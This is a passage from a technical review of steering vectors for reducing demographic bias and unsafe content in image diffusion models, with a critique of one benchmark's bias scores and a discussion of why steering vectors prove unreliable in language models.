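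The direction found by logistic regression can differ from the mean difference. If the second number in the two-number example varied widely among both women and men, logistic regression would give more weight to the first number. Its direction would then tilt towards (1, 0), even though the mean difference was still (1.2, 0.9).

Zaleska and colleagues steered two to four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting at the point in denoising where the classifiers did clearly better than guessing. Fairness Discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.087 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. The gender result corresponds to a drop in the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.06. Steering the same blocks after cross-attention instead was much less effective, leaving a gender discrepancy of 0.365, against 0.085 after self-attention in the same comparison.

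Which way of finding a vector worked best also depended on the attribute. In figures that Zaleska and colleagues took from an earlier comparison, the vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues did much worse on gender (0.305) but better on age (0.052) and race (0.175).

Zaleska and colleagues built the vectors from neutral prompts partly because they suspected that a model works differently when it happens to draw a man than when it follows the word "man". They trained classifiers to tell the two cases apart, which were correct on 62% of new examples for "a photo of a man" and 71% for "a photo of a woman", compared with 50% for guessing. But the difference hardly affected debiasing. Vectors from explicit prompts left a discrepancy of 0.087 and those from neutral prompts left 0.089, although the neutral ones preserved the original images better.

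The method also worked on an attribute unrelated to demographic balance. Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 SDXL images generated from the prompt "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 most predictive of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more.

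López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues, in *Latent Directions*, also used a classifier to find a direction, but they added it to the image in progress instead of a layer's activations. They found that debiasing depended more on the strength of the added direction than on which stored noisy image it came from.

### Offsets to the text

A vector can also change what the image network receives from the text encoder. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the text embeddings of two prompts, such as "a person" from "a person wearing clothes". Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, tried this and found that it changed much else in the image. They therefore fitted the vector d by optimisation:

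d* = argmin over d of Σ ‖ε(z, c + d) − [ε(z) + w · (ε(z, c_o) − ε(z))]‖²

Here c encodes "a person", c_o encodes "a male person" and w is a guidance strength. The expression in square brackets is the noise prediction that classifier-free guidance towards "a male person" would give. In effect, the optimisation compresses a fixed instruction into a fixed vector. Unlike Fair Diffusion, the fitted vector needs no extra noise predictions during generation. (Meral and colleagues fitted their constant vectors to models trained by reinforcement learning.)

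A Stable Diffusion 1.4 text embedding has 768 numbers for each of 77 token positions. When Li, Chen and colleagues let all 59,136 numbers of d vary freely, the images were often distorted. They got better results by restricting d to a single direction of 768 numbers, shared by all positions, and one weight per position, for a total of 845 numbers.

On the WinoBias occupations, the average deviation fell from 0.68 to 0.19 for gender and from 0.55 to 0.13 for race. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a safety vector reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40% to 12%. The same vector could not be used directly in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, but a new one fitted for SDXL reduced the share from 42% to 16%.

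*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) changes only the embedding of the word that names the person. In cross-attention, each word supplies a "value", the information that image positions receive when they attend to that word. For a prompt about a doctor, Lee and Kim work out which value for "doctor" would best reproduce the cross-attention output of "female doctor". They combine the values from 16 layers into one new embedding for the word, then subtract the original embedding to get an offset. Offsets from a single prompt generalised poorly, so they averaged the offsets for chief executives, firefighters and drivers, and left these three occupations out of the test.

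On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the method reduced the deviation from 0.783 to 0.067 for scientists and from 1.000 to 0.050 for mechanics. The same offset with its sign reversed produced more male nurses and reduced their deviation from 0.950 to 0.050. But the deviation for hairdressers rose from 0.317 to 0.417. On SDXL, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83% to 62%, where 50% is an even split.

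The offset is constant, but using it well requires knowing the gender skew of each occupation without steering. Lee and Kim measured this skew first, then used it to choose the offset's sign and how many images to change. For doctors, the method overshot. About 81% of the unsteered doctors were men, and adding the offset to half of the images turned 53% of these men into women. That left only about 38% men, and the deviation was still 0.250.

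Because the offset applies to one word, it can also change two people in a picture differently instead of pushing everyone the same way. For "a doctor and a nurse", Lee and Kim added it to "doctor" and subtracted it from "nurse", which swapped the two genders and kept the layout. They show this for only a few pairs of people, and the user or a program must still find the right words in the prompt.

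### Versions for diffusion transformers

*SHIFT* adapts mean-difference vectors to FLUX.1, which has no separate cross-attention layers. It uses 20 pairs of prompts for a concrete object and 135 for nudity. For each steered block, it averages the difference between the paired prompts' text tokens after the block has processed them, and keeps a separate vector for each token position. The fifth token therefore gets the same vector in every prompt, whether it is a noun or a preposition. *SHIFT* also steers the pooled embedding.

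The method computes the vectors for the transformer blocks at the first denoising step and reuses them at all later steps. In tests, this worked about as well as computing new vectors at each step. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of the model that needs only four steps, worked almost as well on the slower FLUX.1-dev as FLUX.1-dev's own vectors. An automatic detector found 605 exposed body parts in FLUX.1-dev's unsteered images, 152 in images steered with its own vectors, and 156 in images steered with the vectors from FLUX.1-schnell.

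On FLUX.1-schnell, steering reduced detections from 612 to 105. The steering strength depended on a gate that compared the prompt with the concept and on a classifier that checked the activations. Removing the gate from the transformer blocks reduced detections further, to 85, but slightly lowered image quality and agreement with the prompt. Constant vectors for a single unwanted concept therefore worked on thousands of varied prompts without the gate.

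Smaller objects were harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of images, down from 93%, and hats in 48%, down from 90%. Raising the strength also moved the images further from the originals.

### One extra word: Gender+ and Race+

Most of the demographic results above come from short prompts. Li, Shen and colleagues also tested whether their vectors still worked when the wording changed. They added "successful" to each of their five templates, so that "a photo of a doctor" became "a photo of a successful doctor", and called the new test sets Gender+ and Race+. They chose the word because it often leads Stable Diffusion to generate images of men. Li, Chen and colleagues later tested their own vectors on prompts extended in the same way and retested the earlier vectors.

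Both papers compare the vectors with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which changes the model's weights for each occupation separately. The table gives average deviation ratios over the 36 occupations, where lower is better.

| Test by | Method | Gender | Gender+ | Race | Race+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shen and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| | h-space vectors | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
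| | UCE | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Unsteered | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| | Text-embedding vectors | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | h-space vectors, tested again | about 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| | UCE, tested again | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the original test, the h-space vectors removed 75% of the gender skew on the plain templates and 67% on the extended ones, so they lost about a tenth of their effect. For race, they removed about 59% and 58%, respectively. In the second test, there was almost no loss for gender, and the text-embedding vectors did slightly better on Gender+ than on the plain templates. UCE lost far more, with the share of gender skew it removed falling from 68% to 26% in the original test.

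Li, Shen and colleagues say their vectors are stable because they act on the image representation and not on individual words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text-embedding vectors were just as stable. Neither method is tied to a particular occupation or phrase, whereas UCE has to correct words one by one and had not corrected "successful".

Some individual failures are much larger than the average. For carpenters, the deviation with h-space vectors rose from 0.08 to 0.66 when the prompt included "successful", and this job accounts for about a quarter of the total loss on gender. Without steering, the deviation hardly changed, from 0.92 to 1.00. If steering towards each gender succeeds equally often, adding the word reduced its success rate from about 91% to 34%. For doctors, the vectors left no measurable skew with either wording. Chance can explain differences of about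 0.1 between individual jobs, but not the change for carpenters.

Gender+ and Race+ are therefore good evidence that constant vectors usually still work after a small change in wording. They hardly test complex prompts, because the word "successful" adds no setting, action or second person and doesn't state the person's gender or race.

Li, Shen and colleagues also tested some more detailed prompts, such as "a fair-gender doctor is operating a surgery". They had GPT-3.5, a language model, write 200 prompts that explicitly asked for balanced or safe images, and on these their vectors reduced the gender deviation from 0.22 to 0.14. The deviation was already small without steering, and they generated only 3,500 images, about 17 per prompt, which is too few to measure the balance for any one scene.

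## A test on scenario prompts and what it shows

Nearly all the gender tests described so far used short templates, at most with an extra word such as "successful". Kang and colleagues also ran Fair Diffusion on prompts that describe whole scenes. They took its weak effect on gender in Stable Diffusion 2 as evidence that static steering fails on complex prompts.

### Two sets of prompts

For the test, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark called Holistic Bias Evaluation (HBE). It has 2,000 prompts from ten domains: occupations, education, healthcare, criminal justice, finance, politics, technology, sports, daily activities and personality traits. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, first listed people and topics for each domain, then wrote a sentence in which the person does something typical. After checking the prompts by hand, the team kept half of them for testing and used the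 rest to develop its own method, FairGen. Three of the published examples begin like this:

- "A teen was diligently repairing the car in the driveway."
- "The breast cancer survivor shared their inspiring journey at the cancer awareness seminar."
- "A UI/UX designer is meticulously crafting an intuitive and visually appealing interface"

All ten published examples end by asking for a picture of only the person described. HBE therefore tests length and scene detail, but not images with several people or prompts that state the gender. A balanced gender target also suits some of its prompts badly. Almost all breast cancer survivors are women, yet a method scores worse unless half of the survivors it generates are men.

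Some HBE prompts are short, such as "photo of a retail salesperson", the test-set entry that Kang and colleagues published as a sample with the data. They don't report separate scores for short prompts and scenario prompts.

For comparison, they used the occupation prompts, which they describe as basic phrases, from Stable Bias, an older benchmark by Luccioni and colleagues (2023). They generated ten images per prompt and used a vision-language model, InstructBLIP-2, to label the person's gender, race and age. On a sample of 100 images, its labels matched human labels 87% of the time for gender, 78% for race and 83% for age. With a sample this small, the gender figure could easily be off by six points.

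The model may make more mistakes when a person is small or half hidden in a busy scene, which would make any steering method look weaker on HBE. But this can't be the main reason for Fair Diffusion's poor result, because FairGen showed a large improvement on the same prompts with the same labels.

### The headline comparison

Fair Diffusion cut the gender bias score by 34.5% on Stable Bias (from 0.798 to 0.523), but by only 2.7% on HBE with Stable Diffusion 2 (from 0.734 to 0.714). FairGen, which writes new edit texts for every prompt, cut the score by 80.0% and 68.5%, respectively. In the preprint, Kang and colleagues concluded from these figures that FairGen is much more robust to prompt complexity than the other methods. They dropped the comparison from the published version but still called Fair Diffusion "not robust to prompt complexity".

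The experiment also tested prompt rewriting, which adds a randomly chosen attribute to the prompt, and fine-tuning, which retrains the model to produce a balanced distribution. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much each method reduced the bias score relative to the unsteered model.

| Attribute | Method | Stable Bias | HBE, Stable Diffusion 2 | HBE, SDXL | HBE, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
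|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Prompt rewriting | 20% | 31% | 34% | 8% |
| | Fine-tuning | 51% | 54% | 59% | 38% |
| | Fair Diffusion | 34% | 3% | 38% | 11% |
| | FairGen | 80% | 69% | 63% | 82% |
| Race | Prompt rewriting | 31% | 24% | 49% | 10% |
| | Fine-tuning | 71% | 49% | 60% | 38% |
| | Fair Diffusion | 62% | 27% | 53% | 28% |
| | FairGen | 77% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Age | Prompt rewriting | 15% | 16% | 5% | 11% |
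| | Fine-tuning | 60% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| | Fair Diffusion | 63% | 18% | 19% | 27% |
| | FairGen | 78% | 24% | 27% | 48% |

Kang and colleagues don't name the image model used for the Stable Bias scores. It was probably Stable Diffusion 2, since the preprint compares these scores with the HBE results for that model. If it was a different model, the two sides of the main comparison differ in model as well as in prompts.

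### Problems with the bias score

The paper defines the bias score as the parity gap averaged over prompts. With a target of 0.5, the gap for any prompt is at most 0.5, so the average cannot exceed 0.5. Yet most of the unsteered scores are above 0.5, and the one for age on Stable Bias is 0.925.

A second inconsistency appears in a test with other target shares. Kang and colleagues set the target share of men to six values between 0 and 1 and measured the bias score on HBE with Stable Diffusion 2:

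| Target share of men | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.772 | 0.673 | 0.583 | 0.482 |
| Prompt rewriting | 0.745 | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.332 | 0.255 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.372 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.264 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.836 | 0.802 | 0.734 | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.553 |
| FairGen | 0.272 | 0.261 | 0.248 | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.201 |

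The unsteered model produces the same images whatever the target is. Its score should equal the average share of men when the target is 0 and the average share of women when the target is 1. The two scores should therefore add up to 1, but they are 0.982 and 0.482, which add up to 1.464.

No simple correction fixes both problems. If all the scores were twice the true gap, the results for balanced targets would fall within the possible range, but the two extreme scores would have to add up to 2. If all the scores were 1.464 times too large, the highest possible score at a target of 0.5 would be 0.732. That is just below the 0.734 reported for HBE and well below the 0.798 for Stable Bias.

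The figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which appear only in the published version, have their own problems. The paper's combined score for gender, race and age is meant to be the average of the three, and it is for the unsteered versions of the other two models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the three scores average 0.641, but the combined score is 0.732. Agreement between image and prompt should also be the same for all unsteered images from one model, regardless of the attribute labelled. For this model it varies from 0.357 to 0.395, so the scores may come from different sets of images.

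The first table above gives percentages because a relative change is still meaningful if all the scores in a comparison are too large by the same factor, which cancels out. However, nothing in the paper confirms that the factor is constant. A moderate error in scale would not eliminate the contrast between 34.5% and 2.7%, but smaller differences in the table, such as 24% against 27%, deserve little weight.

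Labelling errors that were equally common for men and women would also largely cancel out. If 13% of each gender were mislabelled, every measured gap would be 74% of its true size, both before and after steering.

The small number of images per prompt also handicaps Fair Diffusion. With ten images, choosing each gender by an independent coin flip leaves an average gap of 0.123 by chance. Since the unsteered gap is at most 0.5, such a method could cut the true score by no more than about 75%, even if every edit succeeded. FairGen can do better because it records earlier results for similar prompts and uses them to choose the next gender. Its 80% cut on Stable Bias is larger than any method using independent coin flips could achieve.

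### How much complexity explains

The HBE results for SDXL are the clearest evidence that Fair Diffusion can still reduce bias on scenario prompts. It cut gender bias in SDXL by 38% on these prompts, slightly more than it did on Stable Bias. On the same HBE prompts, it cut gender bias by 11% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and had almost no effect in Stable Diffusion 2. The result for any one model is therefore weak evidence about fixed instructions in general.

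In Stable Diffusion 2, the method still reduced race bias by 27% and age bias by 18%. In the gender test, the instruction "female person" or "male person" changed the images, whose agreement with the prompt fell from 0.276 to 0.260, but it did not bring the genders much closer to balance.

Fair Diffusion had earlier worked on plain portraits in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a close relative of this model. That makes it less likely that the method doesn't work on this family of models, and somewhat more likely that the prompts caused the failure. However, the portrait test used different occupations and probably different settings.

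In the preprint, Kang and colleagues wrote that the competing methods generally gained less over the unsteered model on HBE than on Stable Bias. For gender, the only attribute they had then tested on both benchmarks, only Fair Diffusion did. In Stable Diffusion 2, the gain from prompt rewriting rose from 20% on Stable Bias to 31% on HBE, and the gain from fine-tuning rose from 51% to 54%. If HBE were simply a harder benchmark, these two methods should have gained less on it too.

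The race and age results in the published version fit the general remark better. For race, every method had a smaller effect on HBE with Stable Diffusion 2 than on Stable Bias. For age, the effect fell from 60% to 18% for fine-tuning, from 63% to 18% for Fair Diffusion and from 78% to 24% for FairGen. FairGen computes its guidance from the full prompt, so a direction that ignores the prompt cannot be the common cause. Race and age have more than two possible values, and it is unclear how the paper reduces each to one share with a target of 0.5. This may also affect the comparison.

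Steering all three attributes at once was difficult for every method in Stable Diffusion 2. Fair Diffusion reduced the combined score by 4% and FairGen by 15%, while prompt rewriting and fine-tuning made it worse.

### Different people as well as different prompts

The two benchmarks also cover different kinds of people. Stable Bias supplied only occupations, while HBE includes patients, students, investors, criminals and people described by a personality trait. HBE has an occupation domain, but Kang and colleagues don't report its scores separately or test the same occupation in both a short and a long prompt. If Fair Diffusion works better for some roles than others, its average score can differ between the benchmarks even if the extra scene detail has no effect.

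Large differences between roles exist even on one short template. Gaintseva and colleagues report the results of Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "A photo of a ..." followed by one of eight occupations. The average parity gap fell from 0.403 to 0.167, a cut of 59%, but the success was very uneven:

| Occupation | Less common gender | Unsteered share | Share with Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
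| Chief executive | Women | 3.0% | 45.2% |
| Doctor | Women | 8.1% | 50.2% |
| Pilot | Women | 15.0% | 73.9% |
| Technician | Women | 0.7% | 55.3% |
| Fashion designer | Men | 7.8% | 33.3% |
| Librarian | Men | 19.4% | 30.0% |
| Teacher | Men | 22.2% | 20.5% |
| Nurse | Men | 0.7% | 16.2% |

Fair Diffusion was good at adding women to male-dominated jobs and much worse at adding men to female-dominated ones. It had almost no effect for teachers. A benchmark with more roles for which the model generates women would make Fair Diffusion look weaker, even if the prompts were short. Friedrich and colleagues' evaluation found more even results with the same image model, so settings, occupations or the choice of classifier must also matter.

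A cleaner test would keep the occupation the same and change only the scene. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) did this without steering in *ContextBias*. For 92 occupations, they wrote prompts with no setting, with a setting and activity that fit the job, and with a setting and activity that don't, such as a doctor exercising in a park. They generated 66,240 images with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, and used GPT-5-mini to label them.

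The gender of people in strongly stereotyped jobs hardly depended on the scene. Across all three kinds of prompt, 99% of the nurses were women in every model, and between 94% and 100% of the mechanics were men. Averaged over the four models, the share varied between kinds of prompt by 2.5 percentage points for nurses and 3.8 for mechanics. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate stable associations, so occupations with a weaker skew may respond more to their surroundings.

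These results make it less likely that Fair Diffusion failed because scenes greatly strengthened the default gender, leaving a shift of fixed size too weak to overcome it. For the strongly stereotyped jobs, the default gender was already nearly as common as it could be on the plain template, and the unsteered gender bias score was no higher on HBE than on Stable Bias. A scene could still make the default harder to change without making it more common, for instance if its details also suggested a gender.

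Gaintseva and colleagues tested their own steering method on several families of prompts, but they compared it with Fair Diffusion only on the short template. Running Fair Diffusion on Kolli and colleagues' matched prompts would separate the effects of the scene and the occupation.

### Whether Fair Diffusion ran as intended

The results at other target shares give a reason to doubt that scene detail alone caused the failure. With a target of 1, Fair Diffusion should steer every image towards "male person". The bias score should fall below the unsteered 0.482, but it rose to 0.553. At a target of 0.8 it also rose, from 0.583 to 0.602. At a target of 0 it fell from 0.982 to 0.836, as it should. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the share of women increased whichever gender the method was steering towards.

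An instruction that is merely too weak for a complex prompt would leave the score close to its unsteered value rather than push the images in the wrong direction. Kang and colleagues comment on the variation between targets but not on this reversal, which could come from an error in the implementation or the score.

It could also be a real weakness of the method, because the result for pilots in the table above is similarly odd. If the coin was fair, only half of the pilots were steered towards "female person". Even if all of these were women, at least 48% of those steered towards "male person" must also have been women, compared with 15% without steering. Perhaps the two instructions aren't exact opposites, and a side effect of the guidance makes the classifier more likely to label faces as female with either instruction. In that case, a balanced target could hide an edit that is strong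 in one direction and counterproductive in the other.

The running times are another warning sign, because they suggest that Fair Diffusion made its extra noise predictions in only a few steps. Generating the HBE images with Stable Diffusion 2 took 12.3 hours without steering, 13.1 hours with Fair Diffusion and 14.9 hours with FairGen. A pair of edit texts normally doubles the number of noise predictions per step in Fair Diffusion, yet the run took only 7% longer. FairGen took 21% longer, close to the roughly 25% expected from adding two predictions in a quarter of the steps. Parallel computation could instead explain Fair Diffusion's short running time, and Kang and colleagues don't report the edit scale, threshold or warm-up they used.

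The choice of which steps to steer has a large effect on this benchmark. In Stable Diffusion 2, FairGen cut gender bias by 32% when it steered only the first quarter of the steps, 69% when it steered only the middle quarter, and 62% when it steered only the last quarter, though steering the last quarter made the images match the prompt less well. Kang and colleagues attribute the weak early result to later steps undoing the change. They used the middle quarter in their main results, so FairGen had favourable timing there, independent of how it computed the direction.

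FairGen also had the advantage of learning to write edit texts from HBE training prompts, and it was refined using bias and quality scores from Stable Diffusion 2 on other HBE prompts. The test prompts were new to it, but they had the same style and came from the same language model. FairGen also did well on Stable Bias and on the other two image models, so it had not merely adapted to one benchmark. But the two methods differ in their edit text, their timing and how they choose the gender, so the comparison cannot show how much of FairGen's lead comes from adapting the direction to the prompt. An experiment could isolate this effect by giving both methods the same coin flips, steps and strength, and changing only whether the edit text includes the prompt.

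### Tests on newer image models

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between Stable Bias and HBE. *Strike a POSE* (2026) uses a similar set of models, including Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and gives the settings for the first of these. But it examines how models depict a gender that the prompt names, not how to balance genders when the prompt doesn't specify one.

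The most relevant later test is in *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own method with Fair Diffusion and several others on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The short prompts consisted of "a photo of a face of a" followed by one of 100 occupations. A second set contained 50 complex scenes written by the language model Gemini 3. Both sets used six images per prompt.

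Their fairness score runs from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For gender it equals 1 − 2 × the parity gap, so it converts directly:

| Short prompts | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, unsteered | 0.458 | 0.444 |
| Gender gap, Fair Diffusion | 0.378 | 0.176 |
| Reduction | 17% | 60% |
| Image quality, unsteered | 0.735 | 0.749 |
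| Image quality, Fair Diffusion | 0.740 | 0.484 |

An automatic rater called MUSIQ scored image quality. In FLUX.1-dev, the edit left the images in good condition but had only a modest effect on gender. In Stable Diffusion 3, it worked much better but severely damaged the images, and their agreement with the prompt fell from 0.707 to 0.583. This pattern suggests that the steering strength was too low for FLUX.1-dev and too high for Stable Diffusion 3. A similar mismatch could explain why the three models had different results on HBE, but Kang and colleagues didn't vary the strength to test this.

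On the complex scenes, Fair Diffusion still made the groups more balanced in both models. In Stable Diffusion 3, Chen and colleagues found that it improved balance more than most of the alternatives, but with what they call a "pronounced fidelity collapse". In FLUX.1-dev, it also improved balance more than other methods in some settings, again with a visible loss of fidelity. These results appear only in a plot, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of the effect on short prompts carried over. This loss of fidelity is a different kind of failure from the one in Stable Diffusion 2, where the steering barely changed the gender balance.

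The implementation of Fair Diffusion may also differ from the original. Chen and colleagues describe the method as adding instructions to the prompt, not to the noise prediction. But the running time suggests they used the original version. Fair Diffusion added 6.0 seconds in Stable Diffusion 3, which would be surprisingly long for a few extra words but is plausible for extra passes through the network.

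## Why one direction does not fit every prompt

A fixed steering vector works well only if an attribute requires roughly the same change in the activations under every prompt. If the required changes point in different directions, one vector cannot match them all, however carefully researchers estimate it. Geometry gives the vector's minimum error for a given amount of variation in these directions. Researchers have to measure how much the directions vary in real models, and nearly all the measurements come from language models.

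### What an average misses

Let d_i be the change in activations that adds an attribute, such as "female", under prompt i, and let v be the vector that the method adds under every prompt. One measure of the misfit is the squared distance between v and d_i, averaged over the prompts. If m is the mean of the d_i, then

average ‖d_i − v‖² = (average ‖d_i‖² − ‖m‖²) + ‖v − m‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. The mean m is therefore the constant vector with the smallest squared error, which is the usual justification for mean-difference vectors. The part in brackets is the spread of the d_i, and no constant vector can remove it.

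Suppose every d_i has length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With many prompts, ‖m‖² is then close to c, so the mean accounts for about a fraction c of the directions' squared length.

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length captured | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average squared error with the mean | 0.20 | 0.80 |
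| Length of the mean | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Typical angle between a prompt's change and the mean | 27° | 63° |
| Average squared error if the mean is rescaled to length 1 | 0.21 | 1.11 |

Without any steering, the error would be 1, so at c = 0.2 the rescaled mean fits worse than no vector at all. *CASteer* and several other methods rescale their vectors to a standard length, which hides how short a mean becomes when its components disagree. In the earlier two-number example with a doctor, a teacher and a pilot, the differences had an average cosine of 0.95, so disagreement was hardly a problem.

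An average can also push an individual prompt the wrong way. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for "female" from five prompts. The required change is (1, 0) for three of them, (0.8, 0.6) for another, and (−0.8, −0.6) for a firefighter in breathing gear. The average cosine over the ten pairs is 0.2, and the mean is (0.6, 0). With so few prompts, the mean is longer than in the table because each change makes up a fifth of the average. Adding the mean for the firefighter prompt raises the squared error from 1 to 2.32. A larger steering strength would raise the error further, whereas it would help if the direction were right but too weak.

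A low average cosine does not prove that a single vector will fail, however. Squared error counts every number in the activations equally, including those that have no effect on the attribute. Changing "a doctor" to "a female doctor" may also change the jacket and the background. Suppose that each d_i consists of a shared part, which changes the gender, and an incidental part, which differs between prompts and averages out. If the shared part accounts for a fifth of the squared length, c is 0.2, yet the mean is exactly the vector the researcher wants. If the gender-changing part itself rotates from prompt to prompt, c can have the same value and the mean is a poor compromise. (A vector fitted to the model's output can sometimes beat the mean, because it does not have to minimise this error.)

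### Unreliable steering in language models

The standard experiments with language models use multiple-choice questions. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Researchers build a mean-difference vector from the activations after the short-sighted and the patient answers, then add it while the model answers new questions. They measure the effect with the logit difference, the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other one.

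Early studies reported that steering vectors could control traits like honesty and sentiment, but they mostly measured average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual questions from 40 datasets, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For every behaviour they tested, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on some questions, which they call anti-steerable. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable, even though the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

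The answer format was partly responsible. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. For many datasets, the vector still worked much better with one label than with the other. Balancing the training pairs removes a bias from the average, but it doesn't make the average suitable for both groups of inputs.

They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, which is roughly like moving from a short image template to a longer prompt. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions usually remained easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The average steering effect was smaller with the instructions, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, but this relationship was weak (correlations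 of −0.26 and −0.46).

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 language models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Two of the three methods compress worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, into a vector. The third, DoLa, compares predictions from different layers and adds no vector. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 for the original Llama 7B but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.39 for Qwen 2 72B.

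Da Silva and colleagues did not test mean-difference vectors, so their results are better evidence of how badly steering results can transfer between models than of differences between prompts. Tan's team, by contrast, found that the dataset mattered more than the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' results. But they compared only two models.

### Agreement and separation as warning signs

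Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tests whether the geometry of the training activations explains these failures. For each of 36 of the datasets, Braun built a mean-difference vector in Llama 2 7B from 250 question pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun then compared two properties of the activations with the steering results.

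Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean. With differences of equal length it is about √c, or 0.89 and 0.45 in the two cases above. Separability describes how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction:

d′ = |mean with − mean without| / √(½ (variance with + variance without))

If both groups follow a bell curve, about 2% of each group lies beyond the midpoint between them when d′ is 4, and about 31% does when d′ is 1.

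Adding an attribute can shift every prompt equally along the steering direction even when the values with and without the attribute overlap. Suppose three prompts have values of 0, 5 and 10 without the attribute, and 2, 7 and 12 with it. Every change is exactly 2, so the agreement is perfect, but the groups overlap and d′ is only about 0.5. Here the direction suits every prompt, and the remaining problem is how strongly to steer each one.

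Braun found that both properties predicted a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions moved the wrong way, depending on how he wrote the training prompts. In the six least steerable, around half did. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied by a similar amount in all the datasets, so he attributes the failures to inconsistent direction rather than length.

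In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, so the mean captured at most about 25% of their squared length. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, so the mean captured at most about 6%. Steering can therefore work well even when the vector misses most of each individual difference, as one would expect if much of that difference is incidental.

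Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated this kind of analysis on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality traits, 7 safety and 5 truthfulness. Their main measure was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖m‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

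They also measured directional agreement, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups of activations. Intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent ways in which the differences vary. The table shows how each measure correlates with steerability, which is the slope of the line that relates steering strength to the average logit difference.

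| Measure | Range over the six models | After removing dataset effects | After removing layer effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variance. The simple measures thus did at least as well as the elaborate ones. These correlations are strong for measures that a researcher can compute before steering, but they don't establish that poor separation causes poor steering.

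### One noisy direction or many

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations by mixing a known behaviour direction with other, randomly active features. The signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement both closely tracked how well the mean recovered the true direction, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90. A low score on either measure in a real model may therefore mean that other features have contaminated the vector, making it point the wrong way. But the artificial data contained a single true direction by design, so this experiment cannot show whether real behaviours have one.

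Noise does not seem to be the whole problem, since changing how the training prompts were written did not make steering reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing them, some with an added instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosines with one another of between 0.07 and 0.86, but worked about equally well. Each moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions the wrong way.

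Adding instructions or examples to the prompts made the training differences agree much more closely but did not make the vectors more reliable, probably because the same added text contributes the same component to every difference. Directional agreement therefore helps predict reliability when datasets share a prompt format, but making the training prompts more uniform can inflate it. The same could happen with image vectors. If every training pair uses "a photo of a ...", the differences may agree closely but still poorly predict the changes that whole scenes require.

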